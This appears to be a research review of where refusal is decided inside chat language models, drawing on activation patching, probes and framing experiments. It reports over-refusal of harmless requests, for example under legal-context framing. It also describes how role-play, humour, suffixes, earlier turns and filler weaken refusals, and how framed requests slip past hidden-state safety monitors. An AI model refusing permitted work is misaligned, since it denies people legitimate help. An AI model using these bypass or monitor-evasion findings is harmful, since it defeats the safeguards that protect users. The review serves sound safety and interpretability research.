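# Whether refusal in aligned language models is localised at the final prompt tokens or spread across the whole context

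## What it means for refusal to sit at a position in the prompt

When a chat model refuses a request, it is usually because its developers trained it not to help with something harmful. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the first word, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", often determines whether it refuses or helps. Before writing that word, the model processes the whole prompt and has to combine evidence about what the user wants with evidence about any role-play or joke around the request. Researchers disagree about where in the prompt this happens. Some results point to the last few tokens, others to the words of the request or to the context as a whole.

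### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Each token has a position, its place in the sequence. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The vector for one position after one layer is a hidden state. A model with 32 layers produces 3,200 hidden states for a 100-token prompt before it writes anything.

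Each layer does two things. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the state at position *i* at the start of layer *l* as $x_i^{(l)}$, and the layer's work as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information from one position to another, and *Sightline* (2026) builds its theory on this fact. The subscript 1:*i* means that attention at position *i* uses the states at positions 1 to *i* and nothing later, a restriction known as causal masking.

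Attention adds to each position a weighted average of information from the positions it can reach. In a three-token example from *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the last position puts 30.9 percent of its weight on the first token, 44.0 percent on the second and 25.1 percent on itself. After many layers, the state at the end of a prompt can reflect any of the text before it, even if the last token is only a line break.

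*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes the computation as a grid, with positions running left to right and layers bottom to top, in which information can only move upward and to the right. This limits what a late position can use from earlier ones. If the states at the request's tokens represent harmfulness only from layer 15, attention at the final position in layer 10 cannot read it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a later position must sometimes repeat a computation because earlier positions perform it in layers too high for the later position to use.

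After the last layer, the model converts the state at each position into probabilities for the next token. It uses only the probabilities at the final prompt position to choose the first token of the answer. It then appends that token to the prompt and runs again to produce the second.

### A chat prompt, position by position

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks who is speaking. The table below shows a harmless prompt in the style of Qwen's chat template, with a system text in front. For simplicity, each word, full stop, line break and special marker counts as one token.

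| Positions | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Opening marks | a marker that opens the system turn, the word "system", a line break |
| 4–9 | System text | You are a helpful assistant. |
| 10–14 | Marks between turns | a closing marker, a line break, a marker that opens the user's turn, the word "user", a line break |
| 15–23 | Framing | I am writing a comic play for children. |
| 24–29 | Request | Explain how to bake bread. |
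| 30–34 | Template tokens | a closing marker, a line break, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant", a line break |
| 34 | Final position | the last of those line breaks |

Under causal masking, the state at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The state at "Explain" can therefore reflect the comic play but not the bread, while the state at "bread" can reflect both. If the user had put the framing last ("Explain how to bake bread. It is for a comic play."), no state over the request could have reflected the play, and only later positions could have combined the two.

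The template tokens are the same in every prompt, so any difference in their states between a harmful prompt and a harmless one must have arrived through attention. They also come after everything the user wrote, which makes them a natural place for a summary of the request to form, though it does not prove that one forms there.

### Two hypotheses, and the layer they need

Under the localised hypothesis, the information that decides between refusing and answering is concentrated, by some middle layer, at the final position or in a few template tokens. Changing those few states would then be enough to turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse. Under the distributed hypothesis, the request, the framing and the template tokens still hold separate parts of that information at the same layer, so switching the outcome would require changing many positions at once. In *Why Do Large Language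 Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) pose the choice in nearly these terms. They favour concentration at the end of the prompt, and suggest that this may be because phrases such as "in a joking manner" often appear there and change the meaning of what comes before. Another possible explanation is that the template tokens collect information about the request however it is framed.

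"Distributed" has a second sense in this literature, which is easy to confuse with the first: spread over a model's attention heads and layers rather than over the prompt. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replaced the output of single attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention step), found that none of ten refusals of harmful requests flipped, and concluded that refusal runs through distributed circuits. It made every replacement at the final position, so this result concerns heads and layers and leaves open whether the information is also spread over the prompt.

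Both hypotheses must specify a layer to be meaningful. Before the first layer, each state is only the vector for its own token. If a harmful and a harmless prompt have equal length and use the same template, they differ only in the words of the request. Their final positions hold the same line break and therefore the same vector, so copying one over the other changes nothing. After the last layer, the model computes the first answer word from the state at the final position alone. Copying that state from a refused prompt into an answered one therefore reproduces the refused prompt's first-word probabilities exactly, while copying the state at any other position has no effect on them.

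Both facts follow from the architecture and would also hold for a question about the capital of France. Research on factual recall shows how to treat them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced how models retrieve a fact and found an early site at the last token of the subject's name and a late site at the position where the answer appears. It set the late site aside as expected, "because the prediction is read out there", and studied the early one.

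In their study of refusal, Ganguli and Moraffah divided each prompt into quarters and found that the final quarter dominated in the late layers of every model they analysed. Here too, some of this dominance is guaranteed because the final quarter contains the final position. How far the dominance extends into earlier layers is more informative.

The open dispute therefore concerns the layers between, and a few measurements hint at which ones matter. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, estimated what the model would write next if it had to commit at each layer. For open-ended questions on hazardous topics, the probability of a refusal's opening word at the final position rose gradually from about layer 11 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Specific refusal words can appear much later. In 17 refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines,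 "sorry" ranked first in none at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23. These ranks do not locate the point of decision, as the paper notes, since a word can rank first long after the computation that made it inevitable.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a write-up of experiments on the small model Gemma-2-2b-it, draws on earlier work to suggest roughly how the position of refusal information might depend on layer depth. In early-to-middle layers, the model determines whether to refuse. In middle layers, it writes the result along a refusal direction, a direction in hidden-state space that separates refused from answered requests, and attention spreads that signal diffusely across positions. Late layers turn the signal into words. If this is right, refusal information would be near the harmful words at one depth, spread across the prompt at another and at the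 final position at a third, so two experimenters who each studied one layer could correctly report opposite findings. The write-up's own experiments test only the first stage.

### Reading harm, reading refusal, changing the outcome

Much of the disagreement about location comes from treating three questions as one: where an observer can tell from the hidden states that a request is harmful, where an observer can tell that the model is going to refuse, and where changing the hidden states changes what the model does.

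A model can encode harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last template token. They also found a separate direction for each. Pushing hidden states along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, whereas pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm.

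*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compared harmful requests with harmless counterparts. When a role-play wrapper turned a refusal into an answer, the contrast between the two stayed strong over the request tokens but weakened at the template tokens just before the answer. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful in one part of the prompt and still comply.

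A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, may pick up information that the model never uses. To learn what the model uses, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by activation patching, which copies states from one run of the model into another. Even an intervention may not show which positions matter. Arditi and colleagues abolished most refusals by erasing the refusal direction, but they erased it at all positions and layers. Their result is strong evidence that refusal depends on the direction, but it gives little information about where in the prompt the direction has to be.

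*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a copied state includes everything that lower layers have already added to it, which matters for any claim about where refusal is located. If copying the final position's state at layer 20 causes a refusal, the decisive information had reached that position by layer 20, but it may have come from anywhere in the prompt.

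Causing a behaviour and removing it are different tests. Suppose a model refuses if either the request tokens or the template tokens carry a harm signal. Adding the signal at one of these positions is enough to cause a refusal, but deleting it from one position has no effect because the other still carries it. If the model needs both signals, adding one is not enough, but deleting either prevents the refusal. The same model at the same layer can therefore look localised under one test and distributed under the other, so a reported result should specify whether the experiment caused or removed refusal, as well as the layer.

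Researchers can also study positions other than the request and the end of the prompt. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) labels the token immediately after the key harmful phrase a "refusal onset" and compares patches there with patches at the final token.

### How researchers score a refusal

Every claim that a change alters refusal rests on some measure of refusal. The cheap kind looks only at the first word of the answer. Arditi and colleagues choose, for each family of models, a small set of tokens that usually open its refusals. For Llama-3 the set contains just "I", as in "I cannot". They add up the probabilities of these tokens at the final position to get *P* and take the log-odds:

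$$\text{refusal score} = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A score above zero means that a refusal opening is more likely than all other openings together. The method works because refusals are formulaic. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the opening on one set of harmful requests, which corresponds to a score of about 2.9. On harmless requests, the most likely opening was "Here", at 0.26.

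A closely related measure uses logits, the model's raw scores for tokens before conversion to probabilities. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) subtracts the logit of the likeliest compliance token from that of the likeliest refusal token, in effect comparing "Sorry" with "Sure". Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences more than probabilities, because raising a logit by 2 can add one percentage point or forty to the token's probability, depending on the starting point. They also warn that a patch can change the difference by damaging the model and making all its token scores more alike.

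The more compute-intensive method is to let the model write a full answer and then judge it. Arditi and colleagues generated up to 512 tokens, searched them for phrases such as "I cannot", and used a separate classifier to check for harmful content. The two checks sometimes disagreed. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, one altered model explained that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Another answer opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful material. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore sort answers into refusal, harmful compliance and other.

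First-word scores miss such cases, and they can also fail in the opposite direction. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used the probability of "I can't" as a proxy for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and found it low even for prompts the model refused. The format of the question also matters. When Epifantsev and colleagues posed hazardous questions as multiple choice, the refusal word's score stayed near zero even for items that Llama-3.1-8B refused most of the time when they were open-ended.

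The larger problem for the question of position is that first-word scores favour late positions. The model computes the first word directly from the final position's state, so an edit there in a late layer can raise or lower the probability of "I" without affecting any decision about whether to refuse. To guard against this, Arditi and colleagues rejected candidate directions from the top fifth of the layers, where a direction could suppress refusal merely by blocking its opening word. In Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, *COSMIC* (2025) found that its score peaked between layers 25 and 35 for four of the template tokens but surged beyond that range for the last one. The paper attributed the surge to the last token's closeness to the output, warned of false positives, and discarded last-token directions from layers above the usual peak.

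Judging the full answer reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Each new answer token attends to the prompt again, so the states at the request tokens can influence the second and later words without passing through the final prompt position. Some bias remains because an answer that begins with "Sorry" usually goes on to refuse.

### Monitors and training

The position of the information matters for monitors that read hidden states to catch harmful requests, since many read only one position. In the online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues report that, at the last template token, the hidden states for harmful instructions that a model accepts resemble those for harmless instructions it accepts. A monitor that reads only that position would tend to miss the harmful prompts that the model accepts. Their monitor, Latent Guard, instead uses the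 model's internal representation of harmfulness. On prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it classified 75 percent correctly, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect harmful requests.

Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of their harmfulness. If that holds generally, such fine-tuning breaks the connection between recognising harm and refusing, and developers who want refusal to survive fine-tuning need to know which positions that connection runs through. Training that strengthens only the states just before the answer could leave refusal vulnerable to any framing that weakens the harmfulness signal before it reaches those states.

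## What happens when the wording around a request changes

The simplest experiments on refusal need no access to hidden states. An experimenter keeps the request word for word the same, changes the text around it, and compares how often the model refuses or complies. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, writes the effect of a change from condition *A* to condition *B* as the average difference over *n* requests,

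$$\Delta_{BA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar{p}_i^{B} - \bar{p}_i^{A}\right),$$

where $\bar{p}_i$ is the share of runs in which the model complied with request *i*. Since every request appears under both conditions, differences between requests cancel out.

Adding text also makes the prompt longer and moves the request, so a good experiment includes a control with similar text but a different meaning. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) put short notes before 199 harmful requests and tested four open-weight models in English and five Indian languages. A note announcing a formal, scored safety test raised refusal by 13.8 percentage points. A note saying that responses were logged for service quality raised it by 2.5 points, and a similar note saying that an AI safety team reviewed the logs raised it by 7.1. The two logging notes are alike in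 form, so most of the gap between them probably comes from their meaning.

The test note raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by only 3.9 points, so the models were combining the note with the content of the request. The localised and distributed hypotheses differ on where in the context this happens.

### Replacing one token at a time

Instead of adding text, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, removed it. They started from prompts that had already got past a model's refusals, replaced each token in turn with a neutral padding token, and had GPT-4o judge whether the new answer was still harmful. With a verdict of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the average causal effect of a token *t* is

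$$\mathrm{ACE}_t = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{j=1}^{N_t}\left|\,\mathrm{judge}(x^{(j)}) - \mathrm{judge}(x^{(j)} \text{ with } t \text{ replaced})\,\right|,$$

where $N_t$ counts the successful prompts that contain the token. A score of 0.7 means that replacing the token made the answer harmless in 70 percent of those prompts.

Some of the prompts came from an automated search over tokens, while others were ordinary prose that a language model had refined. In Llama-2-7B, the most influential tokens scored close to 0.7 in the machine-searched prompts and at most 0.15 in the prose ones. On the same model, 73 percent of the machine-searched prompts failed after at least one single-token replacement, compared with 28 percent of the prose prompts. The figures were 70 and 36 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and 76 and 31 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

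Zhao, Li and Sun conclude that prose prompts spread their influence over the whole text, but prose is redundant. Deleting one word from a paragraph that sets up a fictional scene usually leaves the scene intact, so every word can have a small effect while the paragraph as a whole has a large one. Low scores for single words also don't show whether the model gathers the paragraph's meaning into a few states at the end.

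The highest-scoring tokens in the machine-searched prompts included parts of Llama-2's chat template. This seems to favour the localised hypothesis, but replacing a template token in the text both removes a place where information might collect and damages the formatting that marks whose turn it is. The judge checked only for harmful content, so a garbled answer could count the same as a refusal.

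### Personas, professions and purposes

A single sentence at the start of a prompt can greatly change how often a model refuses. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated classic psychology experiments on language models, including one in which the participant divides points between members of two arbitrary groups. When the prompt named the experiment and assigned no persona, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B refused this task 23.8 percent of the time. The rate was 2.5 percent when the system prompt described the model as warm and cooperative, and 1.9 percent when it described the model as skeptical and independent-minded. Across four versions of the task, the refusal rate ranged from 10.0 to 23.8 percent without a persona and from 0 to 4.4 percent with one.

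Two opposite personas had almost the same effect, so the effect may come from having any persona at all. Bose could have tested this with a persona that consisted only of a name, but did not. The evidence also comes from one model and a task far milder than the usual harmful request. The refusals nearly went unnoticed because the scoring software searched for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones, so the software recorded the refusals as formatting errors.

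Stating the user's role can also increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 1,000 harmless requests about sensitive subjects such as violence and crime. In three of the models, opening with a statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court increased refusals, by factors of 2 to 20 according to the paper. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, almost never refused anything. Rephrasing the statement made no significant difference.

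The same thing happened when Kucherenko and colleagues asked the models to extract information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. For the English versions, the supreme-court statement raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 18.8 to 69.0 percent. They suggest that harmless requests on such subjects are already close to the boundary of what a model refuses, and that a claim of authority pushes them over it. Their results may be the opposite of Bose's partly because their statements described the user, while Bose's personas described the model.

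Stated purposes also have mixed effects. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 24 requests that could serve good or bad ends, such as how to get into a locked phone. The model refused 62 percent of them with no purpose stated, 33 percent when the user gave a harmless reason (it was their own phone) and 71 percent when the reason was harmful (it belonged to a former partner). The increase from 62 to 71 percent amounts to only two refusals. The purpose also changes what the right answer is, so a model that refuses less after a harmless explanation may be reading the prompt correctly.

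Larger models vary in how they respond to a stated purpose. *CyberDualEval* (2026) put one of four purposes (coursework, defence work, an authorised security test or benchmarking) before 50 cybersecurity tasks. Three of its five models barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky task, but its rate of helping where help was appropriate fell from 53.4 percent to between 37.0 and 50.7 percent, depending on the purpose. GPT-5.6 Terra instead became more permissive, and its rate of correct refusal fell from 54.5 percent to between 20.8 and 50.6 percent.

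### Earlier turns in the conversation

Text from an earlier exchange can matter as much as a framing sentence, even though it is further from the final position. Jordan's study is named after a sales technique in which someone makes a large request, is turned down, and then makes a smaller one. The study used 60 small requests, each for an opinion on which institution of some kind deserved a particular criticism. In the large version, the model was told to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan ran each condition ten times per request on nine commercial models.

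| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
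| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The figures are rates of full compliance with the small request. Partial answers and cases where the two judges disagreed count as failures to comply, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean more refusals. The larger request, which the models nearly always declined, raised compliance in four of Anthropic's five models. It lowered compliance in the fifth, Haiku 4.5, and in the leading models from OpenAI and Google. The small changes in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were not statistically significant.

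To test whether any earlier refusal would have the same effect, Jordan replaced the larger request with an unrelated one that the model also refused. On Opus 5, the unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points, compared with 36.5 for the related refusal. On Haiku 4.5, it lowered compliance by 30.5 points, almost twice as much as the related refusal did. Compliance was higher after the related refusal than after the unrelated one on all nine models, and the difference was significant on seven. Whether a model complies therefore depends partly on how the current request relates to the content of an earlier one.

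When the earlier exchange was a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution, which the model answered, compliance fell on every model, by 17.8 points overall. An earlier exchange can therefore reduce compliance without containing anything objectionable. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* found that starting with harmless requests and helpful answers reduced later harmful compliance in some models and increased it in others.

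The gains on Anthropic's models do not carry over to other kinds of request. When Jordan used requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused, no model gained significantly and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, whereas the original 60 asked only for a judgement. Rewriting 265 of the requests for usable material to ask for an explanation of the same topic removed almost all refusals, and the models answered 263 of them on all four attempts. Changing the request itself in this way had a far larger effect than any earlier turn did.

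### Joking cues and the order of cue and request

Ganguli and Moraffah suggest that joking phrases near the end of a prompt shift the refusal decision towards its final tokens. An experimenter could test this by putting the same joking remark before a request in one prompt and after it in another, with a serious remark of equal length as a control. Researchers have hardly tested joking cues, and there seems to be no published comparison of this kind.

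The closest work is *Bypassing Safety Guardrails in LLMs Using Humor* (2025), which places unsafe requests word for word in a humorous context and presents this as a way to bypass refusals. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compares lighthearted with malicious wording, but in its prompts the user asks the model to write the joke, so changing the wording changes the request as well as the tone.

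There is nearly as little evidence on fictional cues outside the role-play studies that also measure hidden states. In Bose's experiment without a persona, naming the psychology study raised the refusal rate from 14.4 to 23.8 percent when the groups had realistic names, but lowered it from 19.4 to 10.0 percent when the prompt presented them as invented groups formed by a coin flip. Bose suggests that in the second case, naming the study made it clear that the task was a harmless exercise.

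*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on placement, though it used filler instead of a meaningful cue. The experiment tested models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and inserted up to 200,000 tokens of filler before or after the task description. In the two models tested with both placements, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance on harmful tasks declined faster when the filler came after the task. The paper reports refusal rates only for filler placed after the task, so it does not show whether placement affects refusal.

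With random tokens as filler, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, or to half the starting rate according to its results. Both models became much worse at harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the added refusals, and they could not rule out filters run by the companies that served the models.

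The placement of a joking remark matters because, under causal masking, only text before a request can change how the model represents it. If the remark affected refusal equally before and after the request, the model would not need to build the joke into its representation of the request. If it worked only before the request, that would suggest that the joke and the request are partly combined at the request tokens. But people also read a joke differently when it comes as an afterthought, and a model may have learned to do the same.

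### Why refusal rates leave the route open

Text-only experiments can partly separate recognition of harm from refusal by asking a model about a request in one conversation and making the request in another. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) did this with eight models, which identified 92 percent of requests for research misconduct as misconduct. When given the most covertly worded of these requests as ordinary tasks, the models still complied with 66 percent of the ones they had identified. But asking for a judgement may itself prompt a model to look for misconduct, so the result does not establish that the models represented the misconduct while doing the task.

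It is harder to work out how distant text affects refusal. A persona in the system prompt or a refusal in an earlier turn can change the outcome under either hypothesis, because the final position has to receive that information before the model writes its first word. Suppose one model's template tokens gather the persona and the request by layer 12, and its later layers use only those states. In another model, the final position reads the persona from the system text at layer 25 and the request from the request's tokens. The two models could refuse exactly the same prompts however the wording changed. Altering the states over the system text at layer 20 would distinguish them, since it would leave the first model's opening word unchanged and could change the second's.

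## What can be read from hidden states at each position

To find which positions hold information about harm or refusal, an experimenter records the hidden state at a chosen position and layer for many harmful and harmless prompts, then checks whether the hidden states differ between the two groups.

### Directions and probes

The simplest summary of such a difference is a direction. Let $h^{(\ell,t)}(x)$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ when the model processes prompt $x$, and let $D^+$ and $D^-$ be the sets of harmful and harmless prompts. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, write the difference-of-means direction as

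$$v^{(\ell,t)} = \mathrm{normalize}\left(\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h^{(\ell,t)}(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h^{(\ell,t)}(x)\right),$$

where normalising scales the result to length 1. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). A new prompt with the state (4, 7) scores 4 along this direction, which is close to the harmful average of 5, and its second number makes no difference.

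Prompts vary in length, so experimenters count positions from a reference point such as the last request token or the end of the prompt. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a typical method, running the model on 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests with the same system text and computing a direction from the hidden states at the last token.

A probe learns its direction from labelled examples instead of taking averages. The usual kind computes

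$$p(x) = \sigma\left(w \cdot h^{(\ell,t)}(x) + b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones.

Both methods pick up whatever distinguishes the two sets of prompts, which may not be harm. At the last request token, a probe can do well by recognising individual words, such as "bomb" in one prompt and "bread" in another. Attention can also carry information about wording to the template tokens as easily as information about meaning. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, a write-up of OLMo experiments, warns that a high probe score may reflect differences between datasets that are separable even in an untrained model. It checks for this using test prompts that a language model reworded while keeping their meaning.

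### Harmfulness at the end of the request, refusal at the template tokens

Models usually refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so a direction in the hidden states that separates these two groups could represent either harmfulness or refusal. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues used harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At each layer, they measured whether the hidden states for these instructions were closer to the cluster of refused harmful instructions or to the cluster of accepted harmless ones.

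| Instructions | Closer cluster at the last request token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Hidden states at the end of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, and those at the end of the template cluster by whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring positions, which for Llama 2 were every template token and the three tokens before the template. Averaged over the middle layers, the last request token was the only position where harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused were both grouped by their actual harmfulness in all their models. The instructions were all plain requests, so the check does not cover requests with added framing.

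The pattern at the template tokens may have another explanation. If a model accepts a harmful instruction because it has misjudged it as harmless, the hidden states at those tokens could still represent how harmful the model judges the instruction to be.

Models refuse much less often when the template tokens are missing, but this may not be evidence that refusal forms at those tokens. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) saw the same drop in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and attributed it to the prompt no longer resembling the chats that the models had learned from. Without the template, the models behaved abnormally in ways that did not necessarily involve refusal.

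### Steering the two directions apart

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's hidden states makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, to which the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmful request, the correct answer is now the one that sounds like agreement. The answers they report follow this pattern:

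| Request | Without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Added: Certainly | Added: No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtracted: No | Added: No |

In the cake example, the answer might stay at "No" after adding the refusal direction because the model still classifies the request as harmless, or because the direction promotes words like "No". The bomb example is more informative because a direction that made the request seem more harmful should have reinforced "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction instead produced "No", meaning that the request is not harmful.

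The refusal direction therefore seems to act largely on word choice. Replying to a reader online, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" they plot for this test is the rate of "No" answers, and agreed that the direction may elicit refusal words directly without representing a decision to decline. This weakens the case for localised refusal, since a signal for refusal words would appear at the final position even if refusal were spread across the whole context.

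In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions, where 1 means that two directions point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The steering test is stronger evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts in the model. The low similarity is weak evidence by itself, because a model might encode one concept differently at a content word and at a template token.

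Chua and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer models, with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and found that the separation between the two directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers.

Chua and colleagues report that, of five model families, Llama and Gemma show the cleanest separation, while Mistral and Qwen show more overlap. The reported overlap in Qwen is hard to reconcile with its low similarity figures. Someone who looked only at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B could reasonably have concluded that the end of the request and the template tokens carried the same signal.

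### Features on particular words

A direction averaged over hundreds of prompts does not show which words in a prompt matter. Yeo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look in finer detail. These are networks that break a hidden state into a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has an activation, or strength, at every position.

Yeo and colleagues searched for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They treated the features that appeared in all seven categories, 7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama, as refusal features, and the category-specific ones as harm features. Zhao and colleagues had similarly found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did.

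The harm features respond to recognisable words (a feature for risky behaviour fires on "overdosing", for example), while the refusal features are strongest on the template tokens. This matches the two positions in Zhao and colleagues' study, but the method exaggerates the contrast. Yeo and colleagues excluded the template tokens when they marked the word on which each feature acts, because many features tend to have large activations there. Harm features may therefore be strong on the template tokens too.

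One experiment tested whether harm features drive refusal features by multiplying the activations of the harm features by −3. Activation of the refusal features at the template tokens fell by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama. Changing random sets of features, each a hundred times larger than the set of harm features, reduced it by 5 percent in Gemma and 19 percent in Llama. Changing the harm features also lowered the probability that the answer would open with "I", as in "I cannot", by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama.

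Harm features therefore influence refusal features, but the experiment does not show which token positions this influence comes from. Yeo and colleagues changed the harm features at every token, so part of the effect may have come from harm features on the template tokens.

Text placed after the request gives better evidence about position. Yeo and colleagues appended machine-generated suffixes containing words such as "fictional" or "satirical" to harmful requests. Because the suffix comes after the request, every harm feature at the request tokens keeps its original strength, but activation of the refusal features at the template tokens fell by 72 percent in Gemma and 35 percent in Llama.

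In one Gemma example, the word "fictional" caused most of the fall. Once it was present, reversing the harm features made much less difference. This is close to what Ganguli and Moraffah suggest about joking phrases, since a late cue weakens the refusal signal without altering the model's representation of the request. In Llama, however, the most influential words in the suffixes made less sense as framing, and an automated search may find strings that work for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

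Rewording a request also changes its hidden states. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests that the models refused with disguised versions that they answered. The refusal features were 73 percent weaker on the disguised versions in Gemma and 40 percent weaker in Llama. The harm features were 49 percent weaker in Gemma but only 10 percent weaker in Llama, so Llama still represented the disguised requests as almost equally harmful but answered them anyway.

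### What probes at the final position miss

If the end of the prompt mainly reflects how the model will respond, a probe there should miss harmful requests whose framing gets the model to comply. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes modelled on SafeSwitch, a safety system that reads the final position before the model begins its answer. If the probe detects nothing, SafeSwitch does not activate its separate refusal component.

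Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts and tested them on new harmful requests, both alone and inside jailbreak templates. These templates are texts designed to get past refusals through role-play, disguise or special instructions. Doda also tested the probes on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The figures are the share of prompts each probe flagged as unsafe.

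| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes also caught at least 96 percent of the plain requests in two other datasets, so unfamiliar topics do not explain the misses. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the framed requests but also flag more harmless prompts, and the false alarm rate was already high.

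### Why wider probes did not help

Each probe compresses the hidden state into 64 numbers before classifying it. Doda found little benefit from using more, which is some evidence against 64 being too few to retain the harm signal in a framed prompt. With 1,024 numbers, detection of framed requests rose from 72.2 to 78.0 percent in Llama and from 86.9 to 87.6 percent in Mistral, but fell from 63.6 to 55.7 percent in OLMo3.

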